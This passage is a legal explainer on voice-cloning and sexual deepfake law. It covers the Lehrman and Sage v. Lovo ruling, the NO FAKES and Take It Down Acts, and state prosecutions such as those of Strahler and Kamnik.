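In July 2023 the actors heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating part of a podcast episode. The narration came from Lovo's software. They then discovered that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of both actors' voices, Lehrman's under the name "Kyle Snow" and Sage's under the name "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow appeared to be the software's default voice. Lovo had also played Sage's original recording next to her clone in a pitch to investors and posted the pitch on YouTube.

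When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices were unpopular and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say both voices remained available. They sued in May 2024 on behalf of themselves and other voice actors in the same position.

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy. Judge Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, therefore decided which claims could continue, without finding that Lovo had cloned anyone's voice or broken a promise.

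| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continued |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Continued |
| New York consumer protection law | Continued in part |
| Copyright: playing Sage's original recording | Continued |
| Copyright: training the software on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed |
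| Trademark law: false association and false advertising | Dismissed |
| Fraud | Dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed |

### Why trademark law did not protect the voices

The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, prohibits false association, which means using a name, symbol or similar sign in a way that is likely to confuse people about who made or endorsed a product. Lovo argued that a voice can't be such a sign and that the actors weren't famous enough to sue. Oetken rejected both arguments because a voice can identify someone at least as well as a picture can, and a plaintiff needs only enough recognition for consumers to be confused.

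The claim failed because a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and a client who hires Lehrman is buying the voice itself. Oetken relied on an older case about a calendar that included photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth was easy to recognise, but his photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not identify its publisher.

Oetken was also concerned about newcomers who happen to sound like established actors. Trademark law doesn't require intent to copy, so if Sage's voice were a trademark, she might be able to sue another actor for speaking naturally. That is a good reason for caution, but it applies less to a company that deliberately cloned a voice.

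Someone who doesn't work as a voice actor would have an even weaker claim because, as Oetken noted, consumers don't assume that a completely unknown person is endorsing a product.

The false advertising claim required a false or misleading statement about the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of Lovo's product. The actors pointed to the invented names, but Lovo had openly marketed its voices as clones of real people. They also objected to its promise that subscribers would receive full commercial rights. That promise may have been false, but it was about licensing, which this part of the Lanham Act doesn't cover. The actors also said they lost work because clones were cheaper, which would have been true even if the advertising had been honest.

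### What copyright covers

Copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice in it. Sage could therefore continue her claim over the original recording that Lovo played to investors. Fiverr's terms gave buyers of voice-overs only basic rights unless they paid extra for the right to use the recording to promote a product, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid extra. The claim could still fail later. Tushnet, a legal scholar, points out in her commentary on the ruling, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, that companies often have a good fair use defence when they use someone else's work to compare it with their own product.

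The claim over the clones' speech had no such prospects. The Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an existing one, however close the imitation. Oetken saw no reason to treat software differently from a human mimic. Because Lovo's software produced new sentences, neither it nor the customers who used it had copied the protected recordings.

The same rule applies when a stranger clones someone's voice from her voicemail greeting. She may own the copyright in the greeting, but that copyright gives her no rights over new speech generated in her voice. She would have to register the greeting with the Copyright Office before suing over copying of the recording itself.

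The training claim failed because the actors alleged that Lovo had used their recordings to train its software but never explained, even roughly, what training involves. Without that explanation, Oetken couldn't tell which of their rights Lovo had supposedly infringed. He thought they could probably fix this and let them amend the claim.

### New York's privacy law and the argument from the dead

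The most important part of the ruling concerns two sections of the New York Civil Rights Law. Section 50 prohibits using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and Section 51 lets that person sue. New York has no general right of privacy or publicity outside its statutes, so a living person whose claim doesn't meet the requirements of these sections has few alternatives.

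Lovo's main argument relied on section 50-f, which New York added in 2021. That section expressly protects certain dead people against a "digital replica". Lovo argued that by mentioning replicas of the dead but not the living, lawmakers had shown that the older sections did not cover replicas of living people. Courts often accept this kind of reasoning, on the principle that listing one thing implicitly excludes others.

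The argument failed here because lawmakers had a better reason to mention only the dead. In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), a case about a video game character who allegedly resembled the actress Lindsay Lohan, New York's highest court had held that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait" under the existing law. Living people therefore already had protection against digital copies, at least visual ones, but sections 50 and 51 did not cover the dead. Nothing in the 2021 law or its history suggested that lawmakers wanted to overturn *Lohan*.

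Lohan's case was about images, but Oetken concluded that the same reasoning applied to sound. New York courts had long read "picture" to include drawings and cartoons, and "voice" is, if anything, less tied to a particular technology. His conclusion is persuasive, but New York's own courts don't have to follow a federal judge's interpretation of state law.

Lovo also argued that Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman were fictional characters. New York courts reject claims over characters who merely share some traits with a real person. But the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their entire voices, and Oetken said letting a company escape liability by inventing a name would create a "massive, judicially created loophole".

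The deadline was a harder problem, because a person must sue under section 51 within a year of first publication, and Lovo had publicised its clones well before May 2023. Oetken allowed the claim to continue because a new publication restarts the one-year period, and each new piece of speech the software generates may count as a new publication. If an advertiser posted a fake advertisement once and left it up, the person whose voice it imitated might not have this argument, and the year could run out before they heard it.

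The actors also had to show that Lovo used their voices for advertising or trade. The pitch to investors, the tutorials and the promotional articles were enough at this stage. Tushnet doubts that selling the clones was itself a "trade" use under New York case law. If she is right, the actors could recover only for the harm the advertising caused, which may be a small part of what they lost.

### Contract and the remaining state claims

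The contract claim rested on the limits each actor had set on how the buyer could use the recordings, which each buyer had accepted in writing. Lovo objected that New York requires a signed document for a contract that can't be completed within a year. Oetken held that Fiverr messages could satisfy this rule and that a screen name could serve as a signature. The ruling is useful to anyone who sells recordings online, but a contract binds only the people who made it, so a student whose voice was copied from a holiday video has no agreement to enforce.

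The consumer protection claim concerned Lovo's promise that subscribers would have full commercial rights to the voices. This might have misled them, because New York law prohibited certain uses without the actors' written consent, and subscribers could be sued themselves. New York lets competitors sue over such deception if they lost business because of it. Lehrman and Sage competed with their own clones, but someone who has never sold a voice recording would have no lost business to claim.

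The fraud claim failed because New York law compensates fraud victims for money they lost, not for what they would have charged if they had known the truth. Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price. Oetken also regarded the alleged lie, a promise Lovo never meant to keep, as simply a breach of contract.

The actors also claimed unjust enrichment (an unfair gain at their expense) and conversion (the taking of their property). These claims failed because New York's Civil Rights Law replaces them when they concern the use of someone's identity. The unfair competition claim failed for similar reasons. A New Yorker whose cloned voice isn't used to sell anything therefore can't use these claims to fill the gap that section 51 leaves.

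### Lovo's bankruptcy and the other voice cases

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases. Judge Oetken never ruled on that request. On 27 May 2026, about three weeks before the hearing, Lovo filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted lawsuits against the company, according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken formally paused the case on 28 May, and no later ruling has come to light.

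Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo evidently assigned little or no value to the actors' claims. The actors can ask the bankruptcy court for a share of the assets, but the trustee's costs are paid first, and other voice actors may also file claims.

The automatic halt doesn't protect Lovo's subscribers. The actors could in principle sue a business that used Kyle Snow in an advertisement in New York. But they would have to find each advertisement within a year of its publication, and many were probably too small to justify a lawsuit.

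In a similar case against a larger company, *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett alleged that the company had cloned their voices without consent and let customers use the clones, called "Bella" and "Adam", for free (Pappas, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*, 2024). They relied on the right of publicity and on copyright rules against bypassing digital locks and removing ownership information. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they’ve reached a settlement* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reported that the parties settled after mediation and that this was the first of 48 copyright lawsuits against AI companies to settle. The *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the case permanently, without a ruling on whether the claims were sound, and left each side to pay its own costs.

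Newer lawsuits rely on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which may suit private people better. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint. A person can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without having to prove financial loss or fame. In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs and several other companies under the act, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by the group's lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, argues that the voiceprint is ElevenLabs' actual product.

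The companies can dispute whether training software on speech amounts to collecting a voiceprint, a term whose meaning is also uncertain in identity theft law. In the summer of 2026, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the cases against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). No decision on those requests has been found. Even if the plaintiffs win, the act will mainly help people with a connection to Illinois bring claims against companies they can identify.

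David Greene, a former NPR host who is better known than the voice actors suing Lovo, sued Google in California over a voice in NotebookLM, its AI research tool. A judge refused to dismiss the case at the first stage, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026).

### Why the right of publicity rarely helps other victims

Sections 50 and 51 are New York's version of the right of publicity, but they began as a privacy law prompted by an ordinary person's case. In 1902 the state's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertising posters without her consent. The decision caused an outcry, and the legislature passed the law the next year. The law has therefore protected private people from the start, but only against the kind of harm Roberson suffered.

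That requirement suits Lehrman and Sage. Lovo sold subscriptions and used their voices to attract customers, so they can point to a commercial use. They also charge for recordings, which gives a court a way to calculate what Lovo should have paid.

Eiswert, the Maryland principal, could show neither. Whoever cloned his voice was not advertising a product, so the New York law would not have helped Eiswert even if he had worked in New York. The grandson in a family emergency scam has only a slightly stronger claim. The caller uses his voice to get money, but New York courts understand "trade" as attracting customers to a business, and a fake plea for bail doesn't do that in any ordinary sense.

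Even when a company uses private people to sell things, each person may receive very little. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge in California let ordinary users sue over advertisements that showed their names and photographs to their friends. A later settlement paid about $15 to each person who filed a claim. Such cases are practical only when thousands of people can sue together, which someone targeted by a single fake cannot do.

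### Who the digital replica laws cover

In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that existing laws did not adequately protect people against digital replicas, which it defined as realistic but false depictions of a person made with digital technology. It recommended a new federal law that would protect everyone, famous or not, and would not be limited to commercial uses. It also proposed that people be liable only if they distributed a replica, not if they made one and kept it private.

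Tennessee had already gone some way towards this. Its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect that same month. It gives every individual a property right in their voice and likeness, and defines a voice to include a simulation. One provision covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it. Another covers tools whose primary purpose is producing unauthorised copies.

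Tennessee's law covers people who have no career in their voice. The provision on public distribution does not mention advertising or sales, so it could apply to a recording like the one of Eiswert if someone posted it online in Tennessee. It would probably not apply to a cloned voice that a scammer plays to a grandmother in a private call, because that doesn't make the voice available to the public. Damages are also limited, because they depend on the victim's actual losses and the defendant's profits, and a colleague who fakes a recording out of spite makes no profit.

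California's main publicity statute covers anyone whose voice a company knowingly uses on products or in advertising, and it entitles them to at least $750 if they win. But in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court read "voice" in that statute as the person's actual voice, not an imitation. Bette Midler could sue over a sound-alike in a car commercial only under judge-made law, and the court limited that right to professional singers with distinctive, widely known voices. A private person could reasonably argue that a clone made from her own recordings is more than an imitation, but the statute would still cover only commercial uses.

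California added two laws on digital replicas in 2024. One protects dead people whose identities have commercial value. The other invalidates a contract clause that allows a replica to replace work a performer would have done in person, but only when the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. New York passed a similar contract law, which took effect in January 2025. None of these laws helps a living person who is not a professional performer.

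The contract laws came too late for recordings sold in 2019 and 2020, but they might help future voice actors in Lehrman's position. Lovo argued that Fiverr's general terms gave it the rights it needed, and these laws make it harder to treat vague wording as consent to a voice clone.

New York's section 50-f is similarly narrow. Its rule on digital replicas covers dead performers, and its other protections cover dead people whose identities had commercial value. If a family found a clone of their late grandfather, a retired bus driver, selling funeral insurance, they would probably have no claim under the section.

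### The NO FAKES Act

The main federal proposal, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act (NO FAKES Act), would give individuals a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and visual likeness. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes penalties for people who distribute unauthorised copies and for platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove them. The bill would also prohibit offering products designed primarily to make such copies. It has exceptions for parody, news and documentaries, among other uses.

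Despite its title, the bill would cover private people with no career in their voice as well as entertainers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main supporters, mentions "students and everyday Americans" among the people it would protect, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The removal duty may be what a private person needs most. It could get a fake taken down without a lawsuit, even if nobody knew who had made it, though it would not help against a fake phone call.

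A committee amendment would put private people at a disadvantage. It limits liability when a copy resembles a non-famous person by coincidence, which addresses Oetken's concern about people who naturally sound alike. But a defendant who cloned a neighbour's voice could claim that the resemblance was accidental, and that is much easier to believe when the voice belongs to someone unknown.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026) reported in July that the bill was moving to the full Senate. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December, so it is not law. Roll Call reported that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to include the bill in a larger package that would override some state AI laws, which could change its text and its chances of passing.

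### The case against a broad right

Critics worry most that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid liability. A platform could owe as much as $750,000 for each unauthorised copy, but it would usually lose almost nothing by removing a lawful post. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would encourage platforms to remove too much lawful material and that its appeal process was unworkable. NetChoice represents companies that would have to pay, but other large platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, support the bill.

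The objection matters to private people too. Suppose a tenant posts a genuine recording of her landlord threatening her, and the landlord reports it as an AI clone. The news exception may not help her, because the dispute is over whether the recording is real. The platform has no reliable way to tell, and wrongly removing the recording is less risky for it than wrongly leaving it up. The tenant could file a counter-notice, but the recording might stay offline while she waits.

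Several senators from both parties raised free speech concerns before the committee vote. Mike Lee, a Republican, said the draft could "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla, a Democrat, thought the latest version had improved but its duties still needed adjusting for different kinds of companies. The listed exceptions reduce the risk of chilling speech but do not remove it, because someone who posts a joke may not know whether a court would call it parody.

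Another objection is that a property right in someone's identity can end up belonging to somebody else. Oetken gave two examples from trademark law. In one, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had transferred his rights to a society, which successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business. In the other, a judge ordered an influencer to hand control of her social media accounts to a company that had bought trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court later set aside part of the ruling. A right meant to protect people from cloning could similarly let a record label or an employer control a person's voice after a badly negotiated contract.

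The Copyright Office recommended letting people license their digital replicas for a limited time but never sell the right outright. Voice actors could still earn money from authorised clones. These limits would not hurt most private victims, who want to stop the fake and have no plans to license one. Denmark has proposed protection against digital imitations, and courts in Beijing and Tokyo have ruled on copied voices, so American lawmakers will have other models to compare.

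## Sexual deepfakes of acquaintances: the first Take It Down Act conviction

Congress has not created a general right against digital copies of people. But the Take It Down Act, which took effect on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without their consent, whether the images are authentic or computer-generated. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, appears to be the first person convicted under it. His targets were private individuals, including former girlfriends and their mothers.

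### What Strahler did

Strahler harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). He sent them nude images of themselves, some real and some AI-made. He made sexual videos that falsely depicted one woman and sent them to her co-workers. He left voicemails threatening rape, and his threats mentioned the women's home addresses. He also demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate fakes of their daughters if they refused.

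Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that one woman told police she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. She didn't know who was sending them, and she confided in friends, including Strahler. Beck, who covered the case for the newsletter Court Watch, says he offered to leave his phone on so she could always reach him. Police questioned him two days after she contacted them, and he admitted sending the messages.

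Local police charged him with misdemeanours, and he was ordered not to contact her. Three months later, one of her colleagues began receiving the images. Police brought more misdemeanour charges in April 2025, and he posted a $50,000 bond. In June other women came forward, and the FBI arrested him. Cole notes that Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes. This may help explain why the early charges were so light, but it can't fully explain it, because threatening someone with rape is serious with or without a fake image.

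Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models. He posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, including AI-made ones that used the faces of boys from his community. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone.

### Which charges existed before 2025

According to Beck, the indictment had two counts of cyberstalking, one of producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and one of publishing digital forgeries. Only the last count depended on the new Act.

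The federal cyberstalking offence fitted the messages well. It requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. Strahler's conduct lasted six months, whereas Darien had sent one email. As with the harassment charges against Spone, it didn't matter which images were real.

The obscenity offence dates from 2003 and covers drawings and computer-made pictures as well as photographs. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the child in the picture exists, which makes the offence easy to apply to AI images. But copying a real boy's face is not part of the crime, so Strahler would have been just as guilty of this offence if he had invented the children.

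In September 2026, Strahler received a 15-year prison sentence. The digital forgery count can't explain much of that, since it carries at most two years. Cyberstalking normally carries up to five years per count, so the two cyberstalking counts and the forgery count could together have brought at most 12 years, compared with 10 before the Act. The obscenity offence alone carries between 5 and 20 years.

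An Iowa case ended in the same sentence without the new law. In July 2026 a 20-year-old man was sentenced to 15 years for receiving child pornography and for 11 counts of cyberstalking, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa (2026). He had made AI sexual images of real girls. The older statutes can produce long sentences when the victims are children or when the person who makes the fakes also harasses the victim. The new Act matters more when a man posts a fake of an adult woman and never contacts her.

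Strahler had been harassing women for five months before the Act became law, so the Ohio count under it could cover only what he published in the last few weeks before his arrest.

### What prosecutors have to prove under the Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contains one offence for authentic intimate images and another for "digital forgeries", the federal term for computer-made intimate images.

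The defendant must knowingly publish the image through an "interactive computer service", a broad term that includes websites and apps. Uploading a fake to a public website clearly counts as publishing it. Texting it to one colleague is less certain, because the Act doesn't define "publish". The exceptions suggest that private sharing can count, since they cover good-faith disclosures to a police officer or for medical treatment, which would hardly need an exception if only public posting were a crime. But another clause seems to treat disclosing an image to one person as different from publishing it. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, his case didn't settle the question.

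The image must be intimate, which in practice means showing nudity or sexual conduct. Congress took the definition from a 2022 statute that lets people sue over real intimate images. A fake of a woman in her underwear will usually fall outside the definition, even if all her colleagues see it.

The Act does not cover non-sexual fakes. Posting a realistic fake video of Eiswert insulting his students, for example, would not violate it. Cloned audio isn't covered either, whatever its content, because the Act applies only to visual depictions.

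The person shown must be identifiable by face, likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark. If someone puts a woman's face on a stranger's body, the result counts as an image of the woman. Cole points out that every deepfake involves at least two people. The law also protects the performer whose body appears in the deepfake, but only if something in the picture identifies her.

A fake must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic image. This could have caused trouble for the prosecution if Strahler had gone to trial. One woman recognised the images as false because they looked glossy and mismatched, and the body did not resemble hers. The test is what a reasonable person would notice, and she knows her own body better than a stranger does, but a defendant could still argue that his fakes were too crude to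 count. The requirement is presumably meant to exclude cartoons and obvious parody, but it also leaves someone humiliated by a clumsy fake with less protection.

The remaining requirements depend on the age of the person shown.

| | Adult | Person under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| What else prosecutors must prove | She did not consent to publication; she had not voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; and the publisher intended harm or caused it | The publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
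| Maximum for publishing a fake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |

Consent has to be voluntary and free from deception or pressure. If a woman lets her boyfriend make a sexual image of her or sends him one, that doesn't mean she has agreed to let him post it.

The federal Act's harm requirement is broader than the one in Maryland's new felony. It includes reputational as well as psychological and financial harm, and prosecutors can meet it by proving either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. A man who says he posted a fake only to amuse strangers can still be guilty if it distressed the woman it depicted.

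When a fake depicts a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove harm or lack of consent. But the offence excludes child pornography and obscene images of child sexual abuse, which older laws already cover with much heavier penalties. The new offence therefore mainly covers nude fakes of minors that are not sexual enough for the older laws.

The Act also criminalizes threats intended to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. Strahler's demands to the mothers appear to be the kind of conduct Congress meant to cover, although the reported charges did not include a separate count for threats.

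Someone convicted of publishing a fake must also pay restitution under the rules for federal stalking cases, which cover psychological care, lost income, legal fees and other losses the offence caused. A woman who needs therapy after a fake circulates can therefore recover the cost, unlike the grandson in the scam call. She can't sue under the Act, because it contains no private right of action.

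### The Brooklyn charges

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn have brought cases under the Take It Down Act without also charging stalking. On 20 May 2026 they announced separate cases against Cornelius Shannon, 51, from New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, from Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that Shannon published at least 360 albums of sexual deepfakes showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. These figures include only albums published since the Act took effect on 19 May 2025.

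Many of the women were actresses, singers or politicians, but Hernandez also allegedly posted hundreds of images of women who were not public figures. Beck reports that his accounts advertised some of the images as showing people he knew, and that one album used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook.

The announcement doesn't allege that either man contacted the women. If neither did, cyberstalking would be hard to prove, because it requires an intent such as harassing or intimidating the victim, and a man who posts fakes for strangers may hope the woman never finds out. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors can rely on the harm that followed instead of proving such an intent.

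An unusual question of causation could arise if a woman first learns that fakes of her exist when an FBI agent calls. The defence could argue that the call caused her distress. A better answer is that the publication caused it and the agent only told her about it, but no court has yet had to decide. If people who know her had already seen the images, the harm to her reputation may have begun before the call.

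The format of Hernandez's albums may give him another argument. According to prosecutors, they contained ordinary pictures that "morph into" sexual ones. A viewer who watches a clothed graduate become naked can see that something is fake, so the defence could argue that such an image, "viewed as a whole", is distinguishable from an authentic one. Prosecutors could reply that the final picture is realistic enough by itself. Their reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the words "as a whole" give the defence some support.

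Each man faces up to two years in prison on the announced charge. That seems low for alleged conduct involving dozens of women, although a later indictment could add counts. Neither had been convicted by July 2026.

Beck observes that federal prosecutors have so far used the Act against prolific or unusually persistent offenders, and questions how well it will work against isolated fakes. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that these cases are getting harder to prosecute. The FBI is unlikely to prioritize a case in which an office worker posts one fake of one colleague.

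### The 48-hour removal duty

The Act's requirement that platforms take the picture down may be more useful to that colleague. The Congressional Research Service describes this requirement as the second of the Act's two main changes to federal law. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent.

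Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, must sign a written request, identify the image, state a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. She does not have to know who made the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

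A platform might have to remove an obvious fake that nobody could be prosecuted for posting. This is because the removal duty applies to "intimate visual depictions", and that definition does not require an image to be indistinguishable from a real one.

Removal would have done little about the videos Strahler sent to one woman's co-workers, because the Act excludes email and a private text message isn't on a public platform. Someone can also crop or regenerate a fake so that it is no longer an identical copy, and the victim then has to find the new version and send another request.

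Under this part of the Act, a victim can't sue a platform for ignoring her. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform's duty and has opened a website for complaints. Sites abroad may be harder to reach. Strahler used one based in the Netherlands, which Dutch authorities took offline in May 2026. Prosecutors can also seize websites. Beck reports that American officials announced in June 2026 that they had used the Act against two sites that published fakes of famous women.

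Critics fear that people will use the removal process against lawful material. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that intimate images posted without consent cause serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith if the circumstances made the images look unlawful, and it has no counter-notice process for the person who posted them.

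The objection is sound, but the risk is smaller than under the NO FAKES Act. A landlord could not use this process to remove a tenant's recording of the landlord's threats, because the recording isn't an intimate image. The people most at risk are probably those who publish lawful nudity, including adult performers whose work someone falsely reports.

### The state laws of 2019

Virginia, Texas and California passed deepfake laws six years before Congress did. The state laws covered sexual images or elections, and existing law still governed other fakes of private people.

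| Law | Subject | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, in force July 2019 | Sexual images | Maliciously sharing or selling a nude image, including a fabricated one, to coerce, harass or intimidate | Prosecutors; up to 12 months in jail |
| Texas, in force September 2019 | Elections | Making a deepfake video and publishing it within 30 days of an election, to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors; up to a year in jail |
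| California, passed 2019, in force January 2020 | Sexual images | Making and sharing a sexually explicit fake without consent, or knowingly sharing someone else's | The person depicted, by suing |
| California, passed 2019, in force January 2020 | Elections | Distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election | The candidate, by suing |

Virginia amended its existing law against sharing nude images to cover people whose pictures were used to create fake ones, rather than writing a new deepfake offence. The law requires malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. It would have suited Strahler's messages, because he clearly meant to harass the women. It fits the Brooklyn allegations less well, because posting for an anonymous audience may not show malice towards the women or an intent to intimidate them.

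Texas did not add a crime covering sexual deepfake videos until 2023.

None of the four laws would have covered the Pikesville recording, because Eiswert was not running for office and the recording was not sexual. Almost every state had at least one deepfake law by the time Congress acted, according to Beck, but a private person's protection still depended heavily on where the fake appeared and what it showed.

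### The Vero Beach charges

Florida's law is more useful to prosecutors because it allows separate charges for making a fake and for sharing it. On 2 September 2026, police in Vero Beach arrested a 37-year-old man accused of using AI to turn women's online photographs into sexual images. The investigation began with one adult woman. Sebastian Daily (2026) lists eight initial charges for events between June and August: three of creating altered sexual depictions, three of promoting them, one of sexual cyber-harassment and one of cyberstalking.

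Police appealed for other victims to come forward (Dorsainvil, *Vero Beach man arrested for using AI*, 2026). Detectives later identified five more women, and the total rose to 88 charges, 78 of them felonies (Bureau of AI, *Vero Beach man charged with 88 counts*, 2026). He was in jail on a $5.17 million bond. No conviction has been reported, so these charges too are allegations.

The statute is section 836.13. Boca Post's *Man Accused of Creating Explicit AI Image of Teen Coworker* describes charges under the same section against a different defendant. Megan Thee Stallion won most of her damages under this statute, so it can support a private lawsuit as well as a prosecution. Florida's lowest grade of felony carries up to five years in prison, more than twice the federal maximum for publishing a fake of an adult.

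Charging the two acts separately also makes it easier to gather evidence. Investigators usually need to link an online account to a person to prove that he posted a fake, as they did in the Pikesville case, but his phone or computer may be enough to prove that he made it if it contains the original photograph, the finished fake and the software used to make it.

A charge of making a sexual deepfake can stand even if nobody alleges that the image was shared. In March 2026, detectives in Polk County, Florida, found eight altered images on the phone of a man already in jail. They filed eight counts of generating an altered sexual depiction without consent and, because the person whose face appeared was a minor, eight counts relating to child pornography. The Polk County Sheriff's Office (2026) did not mention him sending the images to anyone. If the person depicted is an adult, the charge of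 generating the image could be the only one available.

### The trooper who used police photographs

Pennsylvania prosecutors had no such charge for Stephen Kamnik, a state police corporal who made thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, including relatives, a district court judge and people he met through his job. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported these details from the hearing where he pleaded guilty. Some of the source material came from secret recordings. Authorities said he also used mug shots and driver's licence photographs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pa. State Police corporal created thousands of deepfake porn images*, 2025).

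The charges announced against Kamnik do not include distributing the fakes. Pennsylvania had extended its law on intimate images to AI-made images in late 2024, but that law punishes dissemination. The state's general crime of digital forgery did not yet exist when prosecutors charged him in April 2025. It would have been a poor fit anyway, because a man who keeps a fake to himself isn't passing it off as genuine.

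Prosecutors focused on how he got the pictures and what equipment he used. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Pa. State Police Corporal Faces New Charges Regarding Secret Recordings* lists charges totaling 608 counts, including 517 for unlawful duplication (copying computer data without permission) and 28 for unlawful use of a computer. Of those 28, 24 each concerned a particular woman.

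On 8 April 2026 Kamnik pleaded guilty to 15 counts, with no agreement on his sentence. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Pa. State Police Cpl. Pleads Guilty to Using Work Computer* lists nine felonies: four counts of unlawful use of a computer and one each of unlawful duplication, illegal interception of communications, criminal trespass, sexual abuse of children and receiving stolen property (a pistol). The trespass charge fits his repeated visits to a women's locker room at the barracks, where he took photographs. The six misdemeanour counts were for invasion of privacy, official oppression, tampering with evidence, misapplying entrusted property and using a recording device in court.

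He received 5 to 10 years in prison, followed by seven years of probation, and must register as a sex offender for life, according to WPXI's *Pennsylvania state police corporal sentenced for sex crimes, including secretly recording coworkers* (2026). WPXI also says he was convicted of using AI to create pornography. That fairly describes what he did, but none of the 15 counts is for making a sexual fake of an adult.

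The computer charges mattered because they applied to obtaining the photographs, whatever Kamnik did with them afterwards. He had searched JNET, a secured law enforcement database, for personal reasons and taken hundreds of photographs of women from it. To prove these charges, prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone else saw the fakes or that the women suffered.

The offence of official oppression covers officials who knowingly misuse their position to violate someone's rights, so it addressed how Kamnik had treated women he met as a police officer. It is only a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of two years, but the women are its victims, whereas misusing a database is more obviously a wrong against the state that runs it.

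The charges do not protect all the women equally. The attorney general said the plea covered "all in-person victims", which seems to mean the women Kamnik had filmed or dealt with face to face. It is less clear whether it covers someone he knew only from her driver's licence photograph. The charges protect his relatives even less if he used family pictures he was entitled to have. He may have broken the rules by editing those pictures on a police computer, but he could have edited them at home on his own laptop without breaking those rules.

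### If the faker is not a police officer

Suppose an accountant makes sexual fakes of his colleagues from photographs of the office party and keeps them on his computer. He has used no restricted database and holds no public office. If he never shares the fakes or threatens to, he commits no offence under the Take It Down Act. He probably would not be guilty under Virginia's 2019 law or Maryland's new felony either, since the first requires sharing or selling and the second requires fraudulent intent.

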